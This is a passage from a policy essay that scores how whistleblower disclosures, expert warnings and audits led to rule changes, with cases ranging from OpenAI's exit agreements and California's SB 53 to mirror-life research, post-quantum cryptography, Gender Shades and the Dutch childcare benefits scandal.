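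The United States is a better place to look for her influence because it had no comparable law under way. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the hearing at which she testified, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children within two weeks of the newspaper's story on teenage girls. Forty-four attorneys general had asked it to drop those plans in May, but it continued until the story appeared. The case scores 2 for the pause and 1 for the bill.

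Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter fitted ordinary whistleblower law much better. Twitter fired Zatko, its head of security, in January 2022. That July he told the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department that about half the staff had access to sensitive systems and user data. Twitter had promised the FTC in 2011 to protect that data, so Zatko was alleging a violation of an existing order. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance.

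No new rule followed Zatko's complaint about Twitter. The government had announced the FTC's $150 million penalty against the company, and the stricter security order that came with it, in May 2022, two months before he complained, so he can't be credited with either. The Senate held a hearing in September, which gives the case a score of 1. Officials may see little reason to write a new rule when an insider shows that a company is breaking an existing one.

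### Becky McClain

Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer's laboratories in Groton, Connecticut, complained about safety there. She came to believe that a genetically engineered virus, which a colleague had handled on an open bench in 2003, had infected her and caused bouts of paralysis. Pfizer denied this, and dismissed her in 2005 after she stopped coming to work. In 2010 a federal jury found that Pfizer had retaliated against her for raising her concerns and awarded her about $1.4 million. The jury did not decide whether the virus had made her ill, because the judge had dismissed that part of the case for lack of evidence.

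McClain was an insider, but she said that Pfizer refused to give her the crucial document, the virus's genetic sequence, which her doctors might have used to look for the virus in her body. She had also found a gap in the rules, since the main US safety guidelines for genetic engineering bind only institutions that take certain federal research money. Campaigners for laboratory workers took up her case, but no agency or legislature seems to have changed a laboratory safety rule because of it. McClain won, but the verdict enforced an existing law against retaliation and changed nothing about the danger she reported, so the case scores 0.

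### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. William Saunders, another former researcher, later told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it, the SF Public Press reported.

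OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to take former employees' equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements or take their equity. OpenAI had used these terms for years, so the reporting probably caused the quick reversal, and the case scores 2.

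In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and to accept public disclosure when other routes had failed.

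### What California enacted

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, adopted some of the letter's proposals. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report the concerns to the board every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace, but was otherwise critical of the law.

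The disclosures probably caused much of this. Booth's *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (2025) and Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* both describe the protections as a response to insiders at OpenAI and DeepMind. The disclosures did not start California's effort to regulate AI, because Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, three months before the exit agreements became public. But in early 2025 SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill, and Wiener added most of its safety duties only that summer, after an expert panel reported to the governor.

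Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The SF Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September, just before the final vote, limited protection for reports of catastrophic risk to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". California Assembly analysts cautioned that some supporters might not have had time to revise their positions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that developers worried about their trade secrets and about employees who might use broad protections unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details.

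In LawAI's reading, covered employees are protected if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger. They can report it before harm occurs, even if they turn out to be wrong. The newspaper therefore overstated the problem when it also reported that employees have no protection at that stage unless they correctly predict a catastrophe.

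The definition of catastrophic risk is a more serious obstacle. The danger must have the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in certain ways, such as through help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. An attack that a person directs does not count, however large. An Anthropic employee who had foreseen the Mexican break-ins would have had no protection under this clause.

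Another part of SB 53 may prove more useful. It forbids large developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to follow their own published safety plans. Breaking those plans is now illegal, so California's ordinary whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for companies of this size, but the employee can also sue for damages.

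The whistleblower provisions score 4, but it isn't clear they would have helped Kokotajlo. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but he wanted to be able to speak publicly. It also doesn't mention equity, and OpenAI's agreements were so effective because they threatened equity.

### The bill in Congress

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to override these rights.

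Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. One clause requires the employee to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Staff at outside model-testing organisations may have no protection against the developer. The bill's text again omits equity. Details like these decided many claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who reported fraud at public companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary.

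The bill has not become law. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the full Senate had not.

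Broader efforts have also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. The whistleblower bill scores 1 for now. If it does not pass by early January, it will lapse with the current Congress and Grassley will have to reintroduce it. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, noted that Democrats will then have the majority, but that may not matter much for a bill that already has sponsors in both parties.

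### Safety rules or whistleblowing rules

So far, the rules AI insiders have changed are mostly about whistleblowing. Their clearest results are OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements, the protections in SB 53 and a federal bill that would extend them. No binding limit on how a company trains, tests or releases a model can be traced mainly to an insider's disclosure.

The leaked documents may explain this. Snowden's documents proved that the NSA was collecting phone records, and Congress restricted the practice. The OpenAI documents proved that the company was using employees' own shares to keep them quiet, and nobody needed technical knowledge to see what was wrong with that. But the danger the employees wanted to discuss was still a forecast, and no leaked document could settle other experts' disagreement about it.

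AI companies can make promises after an insider's warning even when the insider releases no documents. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Altman agreed the same day. These pledges score 2, but Coxon's part in them is doubtful because Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in the day after he resigned, and the employees' letter asking for a slowdown had come out that summer.

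The warnings that OpenAI's staff gave before the Hugging Face intrusion were closer to what whistleblower laws are for. They concerned weak oversight of model testing, as Lau and colleagues note, and SB 53 was already in force. To take such a complaint to California's attorney general without pointing to a broken law, an employee would have needed to hold a covered safety role and have good reason to expect the test to cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The test exposed a limited amount of one company's data.

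## Expert warnings without an incident

When specialists warn about a harm that has not happened, officials have no victims or leaked memos to consult, so they have to decide whether to believe the specialists. Such warnings alone have occasionally been enough to change a rule, mostly in biology, where governments fund much of the research and can attach conditions to the money.

### Recombinant DNA

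In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in Science about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but the signers worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They asked colleagues to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

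The NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, less than two years after the letter, the NIH issued guidelines along these lines for the researchers it funded.

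*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls Asilomar "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. According to Campos, the participants got down to guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability, so fear of lawsuits was partly responsible for the result. Still, it is hard to see what other than the letter could have started the process, since there had been no accident and the guidelines banned several experiments of the kinds the letter had named. The case scores 3 on the outcome scale.

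The guidelines did not cover private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject, and the best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have covered every laboratory in the country. Universities and many molecular biologists, including Stanley Cohen and Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied hard against the bills. A workshop of infectious disease specialists that June had given them new evidence, concluding that the strain of E. coli used in most of the work could not become an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September and none of the others passed, so the bills score 1.

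Two other governments did impose rules on private laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city in February 1977, after a public fight over a new laboratory at Harvard. Britain required all laboratories to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work from 1978. British ministers did not need a new statute, because a 1974 workplace safety law already let them regulate private employers. The comparison with Britain is imperfect, since a smallpox infection at a London laboratory had killed two people in 1973. But the American bills may have failed partly because Congress had to create a power that British ministers already had.

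### The mirror-life warning

Proteins, DNA and many other biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and known life relies almost entirely on one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune cells recognize bacteria using receptors that fit ordinary molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the warning, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that such bacteria would "completely or almost completely escape immune surveillance". The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria.

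Nobody has made a mirror organism. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for Congress, reports the scientists' estimate that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, but no action followed. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, for work towards building mirror cells. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the workshop that recommended the idea, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had taken part.

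The later warning came from a deliberate search for dangers. Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity risks, including mirror cells. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one. A growing group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove that mirror cells would threaten life on Earth. They failed, and in December 2024 they published an article in Science and a 299-page technical report. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that doing so is safe, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reported.

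### The July 2026 policy

On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for creating mirror organisms and gives agencies up to 180 days to put its rules into practice. The policy covers much more than mirror life. Agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work with any biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results and could seriously harm society. The seven results are:

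- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote, printed twice, that adds their creation to the first of these results.

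Research that might produce one of the seven results needs a recommendation from a single new review body, so the funding agency no longer judges it alone. Researchers must attest in writing that they have checked their proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding for the life sciences, and a false attestation could expose them to a federal fraud suit. The policy replaces the 2012 and 2017 rules that followed the bird flu experiments, along with related policies from 2014 and 2024.

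Even supporters of tighter control were uneasy about the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who helped organise the Cambridge Working Group in 2014, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the outcome could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The NIH had already suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible gain-of-function research, and they remain suspended for now. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science.

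The mirror-life ban has gaps too. A company that takes no federal money can still try to build a mirror bacterium, and the drafters conceded in another footnote that stopping it would require a new statute. The policy also leaves open whether laboratories may build mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota opposes building them because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, wants to build them because they could produce useful drugs.

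### How the warning reached the drafters

Relman briefed officials at the White House and the NSA in the second half of 2024, and other members of the group met the NIH and the National Science Foundation. But Biden was president then, and Trump ordered the policy in May 2025, in Executive Order 14292, largely because of suspicions about the origin of COVID-19. His order lists the same seven results but doesn't mention mirror life, so someone added the footnote during the next 14 months.

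The idea could have travelled in several ways. Career staff at the science agencies had heard the scientists before the change of president. The Congressional Research Service sent its briefing to Congress in January 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a meeting near the Capitol in October 2025, where congressional staff discussed the subject with scientists and biosafety officers. Relman also had experience in Washington. Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* describes him as a former senior adviser in the White House pandemic office and a founding member of the federal biosecurity board. None of these accounts names the person who added the footnote.

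Even so, the footnote almost certainly stems from the 2024 warning. Without that warning, people drafting a pathogen policy would have had little reason to ban an organism that does not exist, though the rest of the policy would have come anyway. This fits Kingdon's account of reform, since the scientists had a proposal ready when a different dispute opened a policy window. The ban scores 3, but it has little practical effect for now because some of the people who once wanted to build mirror cells were among those asking for it.

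Elsewhere the warning has produced mainly recommendations and promises. UNESCO called for a global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The British government committed to work on the risk, and an American and a Chinese arms control group jointly stated that nobody should ever create such organisms (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). But no country had passed a law against creating them when *Science* reported on the American policy. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that a condition on American grants cannot achieve lasting prevention, which depends on the major scientific powers, especially China.

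### The L0pht testimony

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, told a US Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable across the country in about 30 minutes. They had in mind an attack on the system that networks use to tell one another where to send traffic, which accepted false directions without checking them. One of the seven, Peiter Zatko, who testified under his hacker name, Mudge, complained about Twitter's security in 2022.

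The senators thanked the hackers warmly, but no law on the problem followed, and the Federal Communications Commission did not propose rules on internet routing security for broadband providers until 2024. The committee's leaders did write a statute in 2000 that required federal agencies to run information security programmes. However, government auditors had been documenting the agencies' weaknesses for years and testified at the same hearing, so the hackers deserve little of the credit for the statute, and their testimony scores 1.

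L0pht was right about the routing flaw, but it described many weaknesses at once, from software to satellites, and gave the senators no single proposal they could turn into a bill. Private companies owned most of the networks and would have had to pay for repairs. There was no standard way to check routing directions until more than a decade later.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large future quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. That year the mathematician Peter Shor published a method such a computer could use to defeat RSA and related systems. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a public key.

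Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders from dividing powers of 7 by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. For numbers with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer cannot find the pattern's length in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could.

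Specialists could check the proof that a quantum computer could break common encryption, so they argued only about when someone would build one. The US government still took 28 years to pass a law, mainly because for most of that time there was no replacement encryption to switch to. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, invited proposals for encryption that would resist quantum computers. It received 82 and announced its first choices in July 2022. That December Biden signed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which requires agencies to list their vulnerable systems and plan their replacement. NIST published the finished standards in August 2024.

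The law scores 3. It passed the Senate without recorded opposition, which may be partly because taxpayers bear the cost. The White House estimated that cost at about $7.1 billion over ten years for civilian agencies, and much of the money will go to technology suppliers.

### The December 2026 calls for a faster switch

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks from quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* states that neither result affects systems in use.

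On 2 December, a month before a deadline for national security systems, the NSA urged their operators to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but that they saw no immediate, widespread threat (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography*). *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) names eight companies that supported the call, including Apple, Amazon and Google. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

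The public has only the warning itself, which nobody outside a small circle can check. Officials had more information. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported. Officials can also explain the risks of delay without revealing the discovery. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported that the NSA pointed out two such risks: adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages that they could read later, and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure.

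The call scores 2 so far. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, but the NSA's advice created no new legal duty, and the deadline of 1 January 2027 comes from a 2022 plan. That plan helps explain the speed of the response, because the agency only had to ask people to do sooner what many of them already had to do.

The new standards may also need repairs. In the same week, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind most of these standards. NIST said it remained confident in the standards. Otto's article puts more weight on "agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another, than on trust in any single algorithm.

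### The 2023 statements on AI

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The request scores 0 because no leading laboratory paused and no government made one do so.

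On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no specific request. The signers included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Five months later, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one section used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used. The Commerce Department demanded the first reports in early 2024. The reporting requirement scores 4.

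ChatGPT probably had more to do with the order than the statements did. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within months officials could see for themselves what such systems could do. The White House summoned the heads of the leading AI companies on 4 May 2023, almost four weeks before the statement on extinction. When the order came out, Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been impressed by fake images of himself and his dog and by voice cloning, and had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

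Earlier warnings had much less effect than the 2023 statements. Thousands of people signed an open letter on AI safety in 2015 and a set of principles in 2017, but no binding American rule followed. The comparison is imperfect because the 2015 letter mostly asked for research. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also helped cause the 2023 statements, because they led researchers such as Hinton to believe the danger was closer than they had thought. So the release of ChatGPT may have influenced officials both directly and through the experts it alarmed.

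The reporting duty is the best evidence that the experts had some independent influence. A president worried only about fake pictures would have had little reason to set a reporting threshold for models that did not yet exist. The White House had published a set of principles for AI eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so some order would surely have come without the experts' statements, but it might well have lacked the reporting duty.

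President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service noted that this also removed the basis for a 2024 framework on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. The company reports were never a familiar public protection, so few voters had reason to miss them. Expert advice had a more lasting effect at the state level, where California's governor commissioned a report that contributed to SB 53.

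### What the effective warnings had in common

| Case | Expert agreement | Specific request | Government control over the money | Cost to industry | Ready fix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Broad | Yes | Yes | Low | Containment | 3 |
| Federal DNA bills, 1977–78 | Broken | Yes | Not in private laboratories | Moderate | Containment | 1 |
| L0pht, 1998 | Little dispute | No | Only for federal systems | High | No | 1 |
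| Quantum law, 2022 | Near total | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes, from 2022 | 3 |
| AI pause letter, March 2023 | Divided | Yes | No | Very high | No | 0 |
| AI extinction statement, May 2023 | Divided | No | No | None stated | No | Part of a 4, revoked in 2025 |
| Mirror life, 2024–26 | Broad on the organism, divided on ribosomes | Yes | Yes | Very low | Not building it | 3 |
| Faster quantum switch, December 2026 | No known dispute | Yes | Partly | Considerable | Yes | 2 |

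Control over money seems to matter most. All three warnings that led to a lasting binding rule concerned work the federal government paid for or systems it owned. An agency can attach a condition to a grant without winning over voters or defeating an industry. This control also limits what a warning can achieve, which is why none of the three scores more than 3.

We can't separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having little to give up, because the two go together in these cases. When the guidelines came out in 1976, there was hardly a genetic engineering industry to object. Genentech, one of its first companies, was two months old. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that mirror bacteria, by most accounts, lack substantial potential benefits, so little is lost by giving them up. A pause in AI training would have cost companies a great deal of money, and the government had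 little funding in the field to withhold.

Agreement among experts matters more when there is no incident to point to. Molecular biologists' support for strict control weakened in 1977, and the federal bills failed. In 2014, critics of the Cambridge Working Group published a rival statement that also gathered hundreds of signatures, Undark reported. The government, which by then could point to the laboratory lapses, still stopped funding the flu research. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who took part in the group's meeting, credited a "huge luck element" for the attention the group received.

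Favourable conditions alone are not enough for a warning to bring about reform. In 1992 the government funded much of American biology and could have renounced mirror organisms without giving anything up, yet the Purdue chemists' warning led to no action. The technology was further away then, and nobody spent years checking the danger and raising it with officials.

### Whether experts exaggerate

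Officials have some reason to be suspicious of expert warnings, because a warning can bring experts attention, grants and influence. David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the Science article exaggerated the danger from mirror organisms. According to the American immunologists' association, he complained that it neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might work (AAI, 2025). Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The warning's funding also deserves some scrutiny, because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looks for catastrophic risks to work on and helps fund the charity that now studies and publicises this one.

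The scientists' warnings went against their own research interests, which is a good answer to the charge of self-interest. Adamala had shared one of the 2019 grants to build mirror cells. Glass came to fear that much of his work over 20 years could lead to a catastrophe. Berg had put off one of his own experiments before he organised the 1974 letter. All three had an interest in finding the danger exaggerated, but concluded that it was not. Zhu also has an interest, since a ban on mirror ribosomes would restrict his laboratory.

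The AI executives' signatures are harder to judge as evidence. The executives were warning about their own products, apparently against their interest, but they kept building them, and alarm can be good marketing, as sceptics later said of Claude Mythos. Hinton's warning is more credible because he left his job at Google that month to speak freely.

When experts warn against their own interest, that is evidence they are sincere, but they can still be wrong. Within a few years, many biologists thought the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had overstated the danger, and James Watson said he regretted signing it. That mistake was fairly easy to correct. Researchers tested the weakened bacteria, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979.

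Some cryptographic warnings are even easier to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results need a computer-checked proof and an expert to confirm that it proves the intended claim.

Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for mirror life. Kalra and colleagues point out that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Some of the sceptics have proposed studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. That would test part of the warning without anyone building the organism.

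## Audits, inspections and test purchases

An auditor checks something against a standard and reports the result. Officials who doubt the result can repeat the measurement, whereas an expert who warns of a danger is asking them to trust her judgement. Auditors also don't have to wait for a complaint, so audits are an obvious way to find statistical harms, where no individual victim can know she has been harmed.

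An audit needs four things to have much effect. The auditor must have access to the system, premises or records. The audit must use a standard, so that people can agree on what counts as a failure. Someone must publish the findings, and someone who can fix the problem must have a duty to respond. The outside auditors that six AI companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will need all four, as will the assessors now embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI.

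Some audits enforce an existing rule, as when an inspector closes a dirty restaurant. Others measure a harm that no rule covers, and can at most prompt someone to write one. A fine under an old rule scores 5 on the outcome scale even though no rule has changed, so a high score does not always mean an audit led to reform.

### Gender Shades

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold the programs as online services, so the researchers could test them without special permission.

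Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and graded each face on a scale that dermatologists use for skin type. The programs made these errors:

| Group | Microsoft | Megvii | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
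| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A customer who looked only at the overall error rates, which ran from about 6 to 12 percent, would have missed the problem. A woman misclassified by one of the programs would also have missed it, because she had no way to know how often the program misclassified other people.

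The companies had no legal duty to respond, but they did. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test that August, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Megvii and 17.0 percent for IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. This is fairly strong evidence that naming a company makes it improve, but Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since there were no earlier results to compare theirs with. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect. Still, IBM and Microsoft both publicly linked their new versions to the audit, so it clearly caused at least some of the improvement. The companies' response scores 2.

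The audit's role in later bans on face recognition is more doubtful. San Francisco banned its own departments from using the technology in May 2019, and several other cities followed. Campaigners often cited *Gender Shades*, but the study tested programs that guess gender, whereas police use face recognition to identify people. The American Civil Liberties Union ran a more relevant test in July 2018, in which Amazon's program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

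San Francisco's supervisors were also worried about constant surveillance, which more accurate software would make worse. Nearby Oakland and Berkeley had passed laws in 2018 that made city departments get approval for new surveillance tools, and San Francisco's ordinance combined a similar requirement with its ban. So San Francisco would probably have passed some restriction without the audit. Boston's ban came in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, which makes the audit's effect even harder to isolate. The bans on city agencies score 3 and Portland's, which also covered private businesses, scores 4, but *Gender Shades* was only partly responsible for them.

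### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The parents knew about their own repayment demands, but they did not know that the authority was doing the same to thousands of others, and many assumed they had made a mistake.

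The national ombudsman had access to the authority's files, and in August 2017 he published a report that found it had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness and recommended compensation. He had no power to order compensation, and the authority did not start paying those families until the end of 2019. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, had written in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should pay compensation, but Parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020.

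Meanwhile, two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used parents' nationality, including in a computer model that picked out risky applications. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, a limited sacrifice since an election was due in two months anyway. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election and formed a new government with the same four parties.

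Parliament had already passed a law in 2020 that let the tax authority waive disproportionate repayments, which scores 3. It probably would not have done so without the investigations, since it had left the old rule in place for 15 years. In 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million under existing European law. The fine scores 5 as enforcement, although the money stayed within the state.

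New rules on algorithms followed more slowly. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022, but did not at first require agencies to use it. In 2023 it put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating the supervision of algorithms. The scandal surely hastened both steps, but a court in The Hague had already struck down a different welfare-fraud system in February 2020, so the Netherlands would probably have tightened its supervision at some point anyway. The register would not have saved most of the families, because the model only chose applications for officials to check, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule ruined people.

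### New York City's Local Law 144

A legislature can require audits instead of waiting for an ombudsman. New York City did so in 2021 with Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the software.

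The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If it selects 40 percent of men and 34 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.85. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though this might invite a discrimination suit.

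Most employers have published nothing. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if the software largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether that is so. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law, considers itself exempt, or doesn't use such software at all.

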